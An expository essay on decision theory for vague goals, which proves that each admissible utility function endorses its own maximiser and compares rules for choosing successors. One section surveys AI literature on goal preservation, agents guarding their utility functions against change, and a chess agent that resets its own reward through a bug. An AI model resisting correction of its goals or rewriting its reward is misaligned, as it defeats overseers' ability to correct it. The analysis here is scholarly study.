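# Why every admissible precisification of a vague goal endorses being sharpened to itself, and what follows

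## Vague goals, and the difference between sharpening and replacing them

In decision theory, a goal is vague when several different utility functions fit it equally well and no fact picks out one of them. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent wants more. Many ordinary goals are vague. A conservation charity's goal rules out a great deal, but its founders may never have decided whether a valley with more species is better off than one with more untouched land. If the charity's trustees can rewrite the goal, which changes does the existing goal permit?

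### Utility and expected utility

An agent rarely knows for certain what an option will bring about, so decision theorists weigh each outcome by its probability. If option x leads to outcome o₁ with probability p₁, to o₂ with probability p₂ and so on, its expected utility is

EU(x) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

and an agent with a single utility function should choose an option for which this sum is highest.

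Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, describes a man called Alpha who is about to enter a machine, the Cabinet, from which a person called Omega will later emerge. Alpha cares only about what happens to himself. A broker offers to make Omega rich if Alpha invests the money he would otherwise spend on a last party now. In the first version of the case, the machine works by chance. With probability 0.5 Alpha survives and is Omega, and with probability 0.5 the machine destroys him and Omega is somebody else. Williams gives investing a utility of 100 if Alpha survives and −100 if he does not, and gives refusing 10 and −90. The expected utility of investing is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and that of refusing is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so Alpha should invest.

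Multiplying all these numbers by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, still leaves investing ahead. In the standard theory, as Weirich sets it out in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, preferences among gambles fix a utility function only "up to a positive linear transformation", much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Two utility functions that differ only in scale and zero point therefore count as the same function, and an agent that moves from one to the other has not changed its goal.

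### Preferences with gaps

For any two outcomes, an agent with a single utility function prefers one or is indifferent between them, because their utilities are either unequal or equal. Decision theorists call this completeness, and people's preferences often lack it. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* gives the example of someone who has a free choice between a ski holiday and a beach holiday and feels torn. This person is not indifferent, because adding a dollar to either holiday would not settle the choice, whereas it would for an indifferent person. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes this attitude as "insensitive to mild sweetening".

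No single utility function can represent this person's preferences. The person prefers neither holiday to the other, so the two must have equal utility. The ski holiday with a dollar is better than the ski holiday without one, so it must also have higher utility than the beach holiday. But the person doesn't prefer it to the beach holiday.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, think it implausible that torn people are simply irrational, because the same pattern appears in trivial choices. Someone may have no preference between bowling and a picnic, and still have none after the tram fare to the picnic rises by ten cents. They add that completeness requires preferences over infinitely many outcomes, which is more than a finite mind can manage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many theorists agree that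 rationality does not require completeness. But most require the weaker condition that the agent could fill in the gaps without breaking other requirements, such as the rule that whoever prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z.

The weaker demand suggests representing the gaps with a set of utility functions. The set contains functions for every complete ranking that keeps all the agent's preferences and fills in the missing ones. The agent then prefers one option to another exactly when every function in the set ranks them that way. Economists have studied the same construction for choices among lotteries. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) characterises the preferences that a suitable set of expected-utility functions can represent.

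A set of rankings can record more than a list of pairwise preferences. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* has a footnote about a diner who cares only about health and taste and must choose among an apple pie, a bowl of blueberries and a cantaloupe cake. The pie is the tastiest and least healthy, the blueberries are the healthiest and least tasty, and the cake is slightly tastier than the blueberries and slightly healthier than the pie. The diner has no preference between any two of them, yet there may be no acceptable way of weighing health against taste that puts the cake first. A list of pairwise preferences doesn't include that fact, but a set of rankings does if some rankings put the cake above the pie, some put it above the blueberries, and none does both.

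### From vague words to vague goals

Philosophers of language use a similar device for vague words. A word is vague if it has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 metres tall, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, however much more we learn about him. *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine 1975) gives a cleaner, invented case, in which the meaning of "nice", applied to numbers, consists of only two rules: a number above 15 is nice, and a number below 13 is not. The rules leave 13, 14 and 15 open. If the nice numbers have to form an unbroken run, one can complete the rules in four ways, by starting the run at 13, 14, 15 or 16.

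Fine's account is called supervaluationism. A vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making it completely precise, false if it is false on every such way, and otherwise neither. "20 is nice" is true on all four completions, so it is true. "14 is nice" is true on two and false on two, so it is neither true nor false. But "14 is either nice or not nice" is true on all four, so it is true, even though neither "14 is nice" nor "14 is not nice" is.

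Fine attached great weight to cases of this last kind. A blob might be on the border between pink and red and also be a borderline case of "small". Then "The blob is pink and small" is indefinite, but "The blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of drawing the lines makes the blob both. Fine called such links between indefinite sentences penumbral connections. He argued that merely adding "indefinite" as a third truth value cannot account for them, since two indefinite sentences sometimes combine into a false one and sometimes into another indefinite one.

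Williams extends the method from words to desires. In a modified version of the Cabinet, Alpha's survival is indeterminate rather than a matter of chance. Omega might have some of Alpha's memories and plans but not others, and there might be no fact about whether that makes him the same person. If a precise reading of "same person" counts Omega as Alpha, investing is worth 100 and refusing is worth 10; if it doesn't, investing is worth −100 and refusing is worth −90. Each reading fixes a utility function, so Alpha's single desire that things go well for him yields a set of utility functions.

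The table has the same four numbers as before, but the columns no longer have probabilities, so there is no rule for combining them. An epistemicist, who holds that every vague question has one correct answer that nobody can find out, could put the probabilities back and treat Alpha as ignorant of a fact. On the supervaluationist view there is no such fact, which is also how a vague goal differs from a precise goal that the agent is unsure about. Nor does having a vague goal imply that the agent is confused. Weirich says of imprecise utilities generally that an agent's attitude has exactly the features it has, and the indeterminacy lies in the number meant to represent it.

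Supervaluationism has its critics, and Fine himself has since proposed a different approach. Keefe (2000) defends supervaluationism at book length, arguing that it accommodates the lack of sharp boundaries with almost no departure from standard logic. Some philosophers find its account of truth hard to accept. It counts "there is a day on which a person stops being a child" as true because the sentence is true on every way of making "child" precise, even though there is no particular day on which it is true that the person stops being a child. But the model of vague goals needs only a set of utility functions and a test of agreement among them, and the work on incomplete preferences provides both without any theory of truth for vague sentences.

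### The valley

Suppose an agent's goal is to "protect the valley's nature". Two utility functions are consistent with everything this goal settles and also settle what it leaves open: u1 measures the number of species, and u2 measures the amount of undisturbed land. Each is an admissible precisification of the goal. We stipulate that the agent's admissible set contains only these two functions, and not their weighted averages.

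The agent's future self, its successor, will choose one of four plans. Plan A might dig ponds and clear glades all over the valley to bring in new species. Plan B might forbid any work in the valley, plan C might do a little of both A and B, and plan D might open a quarry.

| What happens | Value on u1 (species) | Value on u2 (undisturbed land) | Who would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 0 | a successor that maximises u1 |
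| Plan B | 0 | 10 | a successor that maximises u2 |
| Plan C, first version | 4 | 4 | a successor with the "evenness" goal |
| Plan C, second version | 6 | 6 | a successor with the "evenness" goal |
| Plan D | −2 | −2 | a successor with the "revenue" goal |
| Fair coin between A and B | 5 | 5 | a successor that stays vague |

Two of these goals lie outside the admissible set. Under the evenness goal, a plan's value is the lower of its two scores. A and B are worth 0, D is worth −2, and C is worth 4 or 6, depending on the version, so C ranks highest. Under the revenue goal, plans are ranked by the money they bring in, and D ranks highest. An agent that keeps its vague goal has no single function to maximise, and the example assumes that it tosses a fair coin between A and B. Its expected value is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 on either function. This matches a rule proposed by Williams, on which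 the agent chooses each option with a probability equal to the share of functions in the admissible set that rank it highest.

On the supervaluationist test, it is settled that D is the worst plan for the valley, since both members rank it last. It is unsettled whether A is better than B, but it is settled that one of them is the best plan, just as it is settled that 14 is either nice or not nice. Plan C is like the cantaloupe cake. It ranks above B on u1 and above A on u2, but it ranks first on neither, even when it is worth 6 on both.

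Adding 10 to every value of u2 only changes the function's scale, but it raises the lower of A's two scores from 0 to 10, so the evenness goal would pick A instead of C. Comparing a value on u1 with a value on u2 therefore makes sense only if something fixes a common scale, and in the valley example we stipulate one. Comparisons within a single function don't depend on that stipulation.

### Sharpening, replacement and unanimity

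An agent sharpens its goal when its successor acts on only one utility function from the admissible set. It replaces its goal when its successor acts on a utility function outside that set. If the agent comes to value only the number of species, it has sharpened its goal, but if it comes to seek revenue, it has replaced it.

The distinction goes back to Fine's remark that a speaker can close a gap in meaning by "an extension, not change, in the meaning" of the word. Deciding that the nice numbers start at 14 keeps every earlier verdict, while deciding that they start at 30 overturns the verdict on 20. Goals work the same way. A successor that maximises u1 still ranks the quarry last, whereas the revenue goal ranks it first. The evenness goal is less obvious, because it too ranks D last and so keeps every ranking of two plans on which the members agree. It is still a replacement, because it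 overturns the settled verdict that the best plan is A or B.

A sharpening is still a real change. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on vagueness observes that a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it, and that anyone who draws the line there takes a liberty with the word, perhaps for a good purpose. An agent that sharpens its goal to u1 likewise stops caring about undisturbed land for its own sake, though its old goal did not require this.

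The border between sharpening a goal and replacing it may itself be vague. Weatherson (2003) reports in *Review of "Theories of Vagueness"* that Keefe holds it to be vague which precisifications are admissible. A function that counts species but gives insects half weight might be a borderline reading of "protect the valley's nature", and moving to it would then be a borderline case between sharpening and replacement. The valley example avoids this difficulty only because its set of admissible precisifications has two listed members.

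Each member also ranks possible successors by the value it assigns to what they would choose. One option is unanimously preferred to another when every member ranks it higher, and an option is unanimously dispreferred when every member ranks it below the same alternative. Plan D is unanimously dispreferred because A, B and C each beat it on both functions. Plan C is not, if the four plans are the only options, because u1 ranks A above it and u2 ranks B above it, but no single plan beats it on both. Suppose we add the coin toss as a fifth option, worth 5 on both functions. The toss beats C if C is worth 4, which makes C unanimously dispreferred, but loses to C if C is worth 6.

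Every utility function ranks a successor that maximises it at least as high as any other successor. This fact, called self-endorsement, seems to imply that an agent with a vague goal may sharpen that goal to any member of its admissible set, and that every member of the set rejects replacement by a goal outside the set.

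## Why each utility function prefers a successor that maximises it

Self-endorsement follows from the definition of maximising. A successor that maximises u picks, from the courses of action open to it, one with the highest expected value on u. A successor with a different goal has the same options, so its choice cannot have a higher expected value on u and may have a lower one.

### The inequality

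A policy is a complete plan for what to do in every situation that might come up. Let Π be the set of policies open to the successor, and let EU_u(π) be the expected value, measured by u, of following policy π. For any utility function w, let π_w be the policy that a successor maximising w would follow. Then

V_u(w) = EU_u(π_w)

is the value, by u, of leaving the future to a successor that maximises w. Here w determines what the successor does, and u determines how good that is.

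The proof needs two facts. Because π_u maximises expected u-value, EU_u(π_u) ≥ EU_u(π) for every π in Π. And π_w is itself in Π, since the successor could not follow it otherwise. Putting π_w in place of π gives

V_u(u) ≥ V_u(w) for every w.

In the valley, the policies are the four plans. The values below use the first version of plan C, which is worth 4 on both scales.

| Judged by | Successor maximises u1 (plan A) | Successor maximises u2 (plan B) | Successor maximises evenness (plan C) | Successor maximises revenue (plan D) |
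|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 10 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| u2 | 0 | 10 | 4 | −2 |
| evenness | 0 | 0 | 4 | −2 |

The function u1 assigns values of 10, 4 and 0 to successors that act on u1, evenness and u2, respectively. In each row, the successor that maximises that row's utility function has the highest value. The argument compares values only within a row, so the result for u1 and u2 doesn't depend on their common scale.

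The proof requires only that the other successor's behaviour was available, not that the successor maximises anything. It therefore also covers a successor that stays vague and tosses a coin between A and B. Under u1, that successor has an expected value of 5. The expected value of a random choice is a weighted average of the values of the options it might select, which cannot exceed the largest of those values.

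### From goal preservation to a theorem

The idea became prominent in work on artificial intelligence, as a prediction about what machines would do if they could rewrite themselves. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies unless their builders counteracted them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) explains that one of these is to preserve the utility function. His example is an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The changed agent would work against everything it originally wanted, so while it still loves books it has strong reason to guard against the change.

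In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls this tendency goal-content integrity and restricts it to final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake. Agents often change their subgoals as they learn. If the valley's trustees stop digging ponds because they discover that ponds spread a disease among frogs, their final goal hasn't changed.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explains this preference with the example of a machine built to make paperclips that is deciding whether to make thumbtacks instead. Because the machine has not changed yet, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and the paperclip goal will usually lead to more.

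Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved a version of the claim for an agent that acts over many steps. At each step the agent chooses an action and a policy for the next step, picking the pair with the highest expected value. If it switched to a different policy because that policy was strictly better, the new policy would have to make a strictly better choice at some later point than the old one would have made. But the old policy, by definition, makes the best available choice at every point, including the choice of the next policy. No other policy can therefore be strictly better, and the agent never switches.

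Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed how much depends on the way the agent evaluates its future. They distinguish three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future situation with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present function, but predicts that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever changes it makes to itself.
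- A realistic agent also uses its present function, and correctly predicts that a changed successor would act differently.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a machine that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It gets a reward between 0 and 1, which depends partly on whether it wins. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that resets its utility function to 1 in all circumstances. The hedonistic agent types the command, because it then gets the highest possible total utility however badly it plays. If it discounts each step by a factor γ, that total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The ignorant agent doesn't foresee that the command would change its play, so it is indifferent and may type the command by accident. The realistic agent doesn't type it, because a successor with a utility of 1 in every position would win fewer games.

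The realistic agent compares V_u(u) with V_u(w), so the inequality applies. The hedonistic agent compares V_u(u) with V_w(w), which are measured by different utility functions, and the proof does not relate them. This second comparison also needs a common scale, which Everitt and colleagues provide by requiring every utility function to lie between 0 and 1.

Skalse and Shovelain, in *Updating Utility Functions*, describe the same contrast with two terms from the philosophy of language. An agent that judges by its present function maximises its utility *de re*, meaning that particular function, and an agent that judges by its future function maximises it *de dicto*, meaning whichever function fits the description "my utility function" at the time. A conservation charity judges *de re*, since the quarry would be no better for the valley even if the trustees came to love quarries.

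### What the inequality assumes

The proof assumes that a change of goal matters only through what the successor then chooses. Often a goal has other effects as well. Let k_u(w) be the value, by u, of everything that follows from the successor's having goal w apart from its choices. In the simplest case these effects just add to the rest, and u ranks its own maximiser at least as high as a w-maximiser exactly when

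V_u(u) − V_u(w) ≥ k_u(w) − k_u(u).

On the left, u1 assigns 10 to a u1 successor and 4 to an evenness successor, a gap of 6. The ranking by u1 reverses if having the evenness goal brings a side benefit worth more than 6, or if having the u1 goal brings a side harm of more than 6. With the second version of plan C, a benefit or harm of more than 4 is enough.

Resource use is the simplest case. Suppose a successor that maximises species needs an expensive yearly survey of every insect in the valley, and paying for it means giving up projects worth 7 on u1. A successor with the evenness goal needs no survey. Then u1's own maximiser scores 10 − 7 = 3 on u1, and the evenness successor scores 4. Omohundro and Bostrom both mention a similar case, the memory a machine needs to store its utility function. If part of the function takes up a lot of space and will almost certainly never affect a decision,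 the machine may do better by deleting it.

Other people may also react to the goal itself. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) borrows a case from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which an armed robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to hurt his children. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him wildly irrational. Threats no longer influence him, so the robber gains nothing by carrying them out. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a similar exception for machines, in which an agent can add a desire for costly revenge to its utility function and show the result to its rivals to deter them from attacking. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that may lose good deals because nobody trusts it to keep its word. It can solve this by coming to value promise-keeping for its own sake and letting others check that it does.

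Miller and colleagues use an example to answer the objection that an agent could keep u and simply adopt any behaviour that is better by u. A gunman has a scanner that reads utility functions, and he will destroy everything the agent values unless it changes its utility function. The agent can't keep u and pretend to have changed, because the scanner would reveal it. When nobody can see the goal, pretending works just as well and the exception disappears. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the threat comes from a more powerful AI, which kidnaps a paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. In all these cases the agent still judges the change by its present utility function, and gives up its goal because that function ranks the outcome of doing so higher.

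An agent may also value having a particular goal. In an extreme example, Omohundro defines utility as the length of time for which the utility function stored inside the agent is zero. The agent maximises this utility by overwriting the stored function with zero. Bostrom gives a more familiar example, a person who wants to become someone moved by compassion. If the valley's trustees cared about species but also wanted, for its own sake, to be people who loved untouched land, that wish would add to k_u(w) for any w that included such love. Everitt and colleagues exclude these cases by assuming that utility depends on what happens in the world and not on how the agent has modified itself.

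A successor with different beliefs or abilities may choose differently even if it has the same goal. If a successor with the u1 goal wrongly believed that forbidding all work in the valley attracts the most species, it would choose plan B, which is worth 0 on u1. A well-informed evenness successor would choose C, which is worth 4. By u1, then, a well-informed successor with a different goal can be better than a misinformed one with the u1 goal. The inequality therefore compares successors that share the agent's beliefs and have the same abilities. A parallel inequality holds for the beliefs themselves.

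The last assumption concerns how the agent discounts future benefits. People usually care less about a benefit the further off it is, and economists usually model this by multiplying its value by δ for each period of delay, where δ is between 0 and 1. Under this rule, the relative weight of two future dates never changes as they get closer. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, point out that rationality doesn't require this rule and that under almost every other way of discounting, the relative weights do change. Their example divides a benefit by 1 + t, where t is the number of days until it arrives. On Tuesday the agent will choose between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, the 16 is worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30 is worth 30/3 = 10, so the agent wants its successor to wait. But on Tuesday the 16 is worth 16 and the 30 is worth 30/2 = 15, so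 the successor takes the 16.

Judged on Monday, then, a successor with the same formula is worth 8, and one with an altered formula could be worth 10. Miller and Yampolskiy's alteration is to divide by 1 + t + m, where m is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday m is 1, so the 16 is worth 16/2 = 8, the 30 is worth 30/3 = 10, and the successor waits. The inequality still holds if u stands for Monday's ranking of whole futures, since the altered successor is the one that maximises that ranking. The false assumption is that a successor with the same formula has the same goal. Hibbard's proof avoids the problem by assuming a constant discount rate.

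### When the preference is only weak

The inequality allows ties, which are common. V_u(u) equals V_u(w) whenever the policy that a w-maximiser would follow is also one of the best by u. Suppose a function counts species, with orchids counted twice, and still ranks plan A first. Its successor does exactly what a u1 successor does, so both are worth 10 by u1. The preference is strict only if the other successor might do something suboptimal by u.

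A successor can also face ties. If w gives every plan the same value, as the reset chess machine's function does, the successor may choose A or the quarry, and V_u1(w) is 10 in one case and −2 in the other. The inequality holds either way, but V_u1(w) has no single value until we specify how the successor breaks ties.

Hibbard dealt with ties by assuming that an agent changes its policy only for a strict gain, since otherwise the change isn't worth the trouble. Everitt and colleagues dropped that assumption. They proved that even if a realistic agent breaks ties arbitrarily, every policy it switches to will make choices that are as good, by the original function, as those of the policy it started with. Their guarantee covers only situations that can arise under the agent's policy, so an agent that accepts a tied change is relying on its list of possible situations. The orchid-counting successor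 is harmless while the four plans are the only ones, but if someone unexpectedly offered a fifth plan that traded ten beetle species for six orchids, the two successors could choose differently.

### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the step from "keeping a goal helps to achieve it" to "a rational agent will keep its goal". They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The argument for goal preservation appeals only to means-rationality. But they argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because it has not yet failed at the goal before the change and no longer has the goal afterwards.

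A critic in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* simplifies one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and on the second day has no wish to continue. On Southan and colleagues' view she is never irrational, because she doesn't neglect the means to her current goals on either day. The critic replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue and knows it won't be blue unless she presses. Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that means-rationality doesn't forbid an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have by the time it fails. The critic thinks this confuses failing to achieve a goal with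 failing to take the necessary means to it, and that only the second is irrational.

The critic is right about agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent compares its options using the utility function it has when it chooses, and that function covers the second day as well as the first. Another commenter makes the same point with the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. The commenter counts one failure if she abandons the goal and none if she keeps it. Southan counts none in either case, and suggests that an agent could use its current goal to evaluate the future and still treat failing at that goal as irrelevant in a future where it no longer has it.

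Some goals are like that. If Ronya wants cake only on days when she still fancies it, she is no worse off if she loses the taste for it. But a utility function that represents this wish must depend on which goals she will have, which breaks the assumption that utility depends only on what happens in the world. Protecting a valley is a different sort of goal, because u1 assigns −2 to a quarry whether or not the trustees still care about species when it opens.

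Southan accepts in the same discussion that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and denies only that rationality requires preserving it. Both sides therefore accept the inequality. If the objection succeeded, it would weaken the second conclusion drawn from self-endorsement, because an agent could accept a replacement that u1 ranks lower without being irrational.

### Why self-endorsement cannot pick out the members

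Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that a realistic agent scores well on its original utility function. The proof above does not use the admissible set, so it holds for any utility function u. In the table, evenness gives its own successor 4 and every other successor at most 0. The revenue goal ranks the successor that opens the quarry highest. A function that counted paperclips would endorse a successor that filled the valley with paperclip factories, if that option were available.

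The function u1 endorses a successor that maximises u1, but this justifies sharpening the charity's goal to u1 only if u1 belongs to the admissible set. Without that condition, a trustee could replace "u1" with "revenue" and conclude by the same reasoning that the charity may open the quarry, even though the charity's goal already ranks the quarry as the worst of the four plans.

Low rankings do not separate members from outsiders either. u1 assigns 4 to the evenness successor and 0 to the u2 successor, although u2 is a member and evenness is not. If u1's rankings were a test of admissibility, evenness would count as closer to the charity's goal than u2.

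So any permission to sharpen has to come from membership in the set. The ranking of successors by u1 matters for the charity because u1, unlike the revenue goal, respects everything the charity's goal settles. Each member also ranks no successor above the one that maximises it. But u2 is a member too, and it assigns the u1 successor a value of 0. Whether one member's endorsement is enough for permission when another member ranks the same successor so low depends on the agent's decision rule.

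## Which decision rules permit every sharpening within the set

If an agent could do only what every member of its admissible set ranks first, the valley's trustees would have no permissible option, because u1 and u2 rank different options first. Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* finds the same problem for agents whose probabilities are unsettled. Often no option is best on every ranking, so the rule selects nothing and gives the agent no guidance. Decision theorists have therefore proposed weaker rules, which differ in which sharpenings they permit.

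Suppose the trustees can sharpen the charity's goal to u1 or u2, replace it with evenness or revenue, or leave it vague. An option's value on a member of the set is the expected value, calculated using that member, of what the resulting successor would do.

| Option | Value on u1 | Value on u2 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpen to u1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharpen to u2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Adopt evenness | 4 or 6 | 4 or 6 | 4 or 6 |
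| Adopt revenue | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Stay vague | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Most of the rules come from work on agents with one utility function and several probability functions. Each probability function gives its own expected values, so such an agent also has several rankings, and no fact picks out one of them.

### Permission from a single member

Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, defends a rule he had proposed in the 1970s. He calls an option E-admissible ("E" for expectation) if at least one member ranks it at the top of the menu. Let M be the menu, U the admissible set, and u(x) the expected value of option x on the function u. Then

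x is E-admissible in M if some u in U has u(x) ≥ u(y) for every y in M.

Levi argues that an agent may decide by any function it has not ruled out, so an option that maximises such a function remains open to it. He holds that a rational agent never chooses an option that is best on none of the remaining functions. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, trace a precursor of this rule to the statistician Leonard Savage, who defended it for groups that have to decide together.

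Levi treats E-admissibility as necessary for a permissible choice, and an agent may then apply further tests. Williams considers a version on which it is also sufficient, which he calls Caprice, following Brian Weatherson. Under Caprice, Alpha may invest or refuse before he enters the Cabinet. In *Decision making with imprecise probabilities*, Weatherson concluded that all earlier ways of extending decision theory to unsettled probabilities were incoherent, and offered a more modest rule. Weirich (2021) likewise permits any act that maximises expected utility on some admissible pair of probabilities and utilities.

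Maximality is more lenient. Amartya Sen and Hans Herzberger developed it in work on preference and social choice, and Peter Walley adopted it for unsettled probabilities. It forbids an option only if every member ranks the same alternative higher, which is the same as the following condition:

x is maximal in M if, for every y in M, some u in U has u(x) ≥ u(y).

The definitions of E-admissibility and maximality in *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) differ in the order of "some" and "every". An option x is E-admissible if some member of the set ranks it at least as high as every rival. It is maximal if, for every rival, some member ranks x at least as high as that rival, and the member can differ from rival to rival. Every E-admissible option is therefore maximal, but some maximal options are not E-admissible. For example, when evenness is worth 4, staying vague is maximal but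 not E-admissible. It beats sharpening to u1 on u2, sharpening to u2 on u1, and the other two options on both, but neither member ranks it first.

If the menu M contains only choices among successors, E-admissibility and maximality both permit sharpening to any member of the set. Let u be any member, and let x_u be the option of sharpening to u. By self-endorsement, u ranks a successor that maximises u at least as high as any other successor, including one that stays vague. So u(x_u) ≥ u(y) for every y in M, which makes x_u E-admissible. It is also maximal, because for every y in M at least one member, u, ranks x_u at least as high as y.

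Both definitions refer to "some u in U", and the revenue goal is not in U, so its high ranking of its own successor is irrelevant. The proof doesn't mention the other members of U. If the admissible set had a hundred functions, ninety-nine of which measured untouched land in slightly different ways, the trustees could still sharpen the goal to the one that counted species. Williams's rule of proportional random choice would give that sharpening one chance in a hundred.

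### When the menu contains something better

The proof assumes that the trustees are choosing only among successors, and that a successor's goal matters only through what the successor does. Suppose a donor offers a grant to charities that keep their founding goal. The trustees could keep the vague goal, firmly plan to act on u1 anyway, and collect the grant, which is worth 1 on each function. This sixth option leads to plan A plus the grant, so it is worth 11 on u1 and 1 on u2.

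Sharpening to u1 is worth 10 under one member and 0 under the other, so both now rank it below the sixth option, and neither E-admissibility nor maximality permits it. Yet u1 still ranks sharpening to u1 above every other change of goal, so self-endorsement remains true. Self-endorsement guarantees only that u1 ranks its own maximiser first among successors, not among everything the trustees could do.

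Even a tiny grant would make sharpening impermissible, as long as it has positive value on both members, because without the grant, keeping the vague goal and carrying out the plan would be worth 10 and 0, exactly as much as sharpening. This depends on the trustees being able to keep to their plan without rewriting the goal. If they would probably waver, the sixth option is worth less than 11 on u1, and sharpening may again come first.

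Under E-admissibility, sharpening to u is permissible if the menu contains nothing that u ranks higher. It is also permissible if another member ranks it first, but in the valley only u1 ever ranks sharpening to u1 first. Maximality requires less. Suppose that accepting the grant also meant letting the donor build a road, so that the sixth option was worth 11 on u1 and −1 on u2. Sharpening to u1 would no longer be E-admissible, because u1 would rank the sixth option first and u2 would rank sharpening to u2 first. But sharpening to u1 would still be maximal, because u2 would rank it above the option with the road.

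Under both E-admissibility and maximality, adding options can rule out an option that was permissible, but it can't make an impermissible one permissible. Bradley calls the second property contraction consistency and illustrates it with a diner who violates it. The diner picks chicken from a menu of fish, steak and chicken, learns that the fish has run out, and switches to steak. The switch seems odd because the diner had not wanted the fish. Under either rule, if the trustees may sharpen to u1 when all five options are available, they still may when some of the others are removed.

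### Rules that forbid both sharpenings

Gamma-maximin gives each option the lowest value that any member assigns to it, and requires the agent to choose an option for which this number is highest:

choose x in M to maximise the minimum of u(x) over all u in U.

The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin recommended this rule in 1982, and the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for preferences of this form in 1989. Schervish and colleagues compare the rule with the two above in a small example. One option pays 1 in the first of two states and nothing in the second, another pays the reverse, and a third pays 0.4 in both. The agent's probabilities for the first state run from 0.25 to 0.75. The first two options each have a lowest expected value of 0.25, so gamma-maximin selects the third. But at every probability in that range, one of the first two has an expected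 value of at least 0.5, so the third is not E-admissible, though it is maximal.

In the valley case, too, each sharpening has a lowest value of 0, because the other member assigns it 0, and staying vague has a lowest value of 5. If evenness is worth 4, gamma-maximin requires the trustees to keep the goal vague. If evenness is worth 6, the rule requires them to adopt evenness, a goal outside the admissible set, even though each member ranks some other option higher.

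This second result is less surprising because gamma-maximin scores sure plans the same way as the evenness goal and differs from it only over lotteries. A coin toss between plans A and B is worth 0 on the evenness goal, which scores each plan before averaging, and 5 under gamma-maximin, which averages the two plans on each member before taking the minimum.

The result also depends on how cautious the rule is. Bradley discusses a family of rules that give weight α to an option's lowest value and 1 − α to its highest. Gamma-maximin is the case where α is 1. Under these rules, sharpening to either member scores 10(1 − α), while staying vague scores 5 whatever α is. When evenness is worth 4, an agent with α below 0.5 must sharpen. When evenness is worth 6, the threshold falls to 0.4.

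The economist Truman Bewley reached a ban on sharpening by another route. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, published a theory that he had first circulated in 1986, in which an agent compares options by a set of probability functions and prefers one only if it has the higher expected value on all of them. He added what he calls an inertia assumption: the agent keeps its existing plan unless it prefers the alternative. If s is the status quo, then

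the agent moves from s to x only if u(x) > u(s) for every u in U.

If staying vague is the status quo, the trustees may change their goal only if the change scores more than 5 on both functions. Sharpening to u1 scores 10 on u1 but 0 on u2, so it fails. Evenness fails if it scores 4 on both functions but passes if it scores 6. In that case the trustees must adopt it, because Bewley also requires that no available alternative beat the agent's choice on every function. The status-quo rule therefore forbids both sharpenings but can require a replacement.

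The result depends on where the agent starts. If the founders had already appointed a manager who followed u1, the same rule would keep that manager, because u1 ranks every alternative lower. Bewley's first formal version also applies only to surprise opportunities, to which the agent had given probability zero, so it would not cover trustees who had always expected to review the charity's goal. His second version allows for opportunities the agent foresees, but needs extra assumptions about their independence from the agent's other plans. A third, looser version covers agents who cannot plan for everything.

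### Why some of these rules need a common scale

E-admissibility, maximality and Bewley's test compare values only within one member, so they don't need a common scale for u1 and u2.

Gamma-maximin, like the evenness goal, depends on how the values of u1 compare with those of u2. If 10 is added to every value of u2, the lowest value is 10 for sharpening to u1, 5 for staying vague, and at most 6 for evenness. Gamma-maximin then requires sharpening to u1, which it forbade before.

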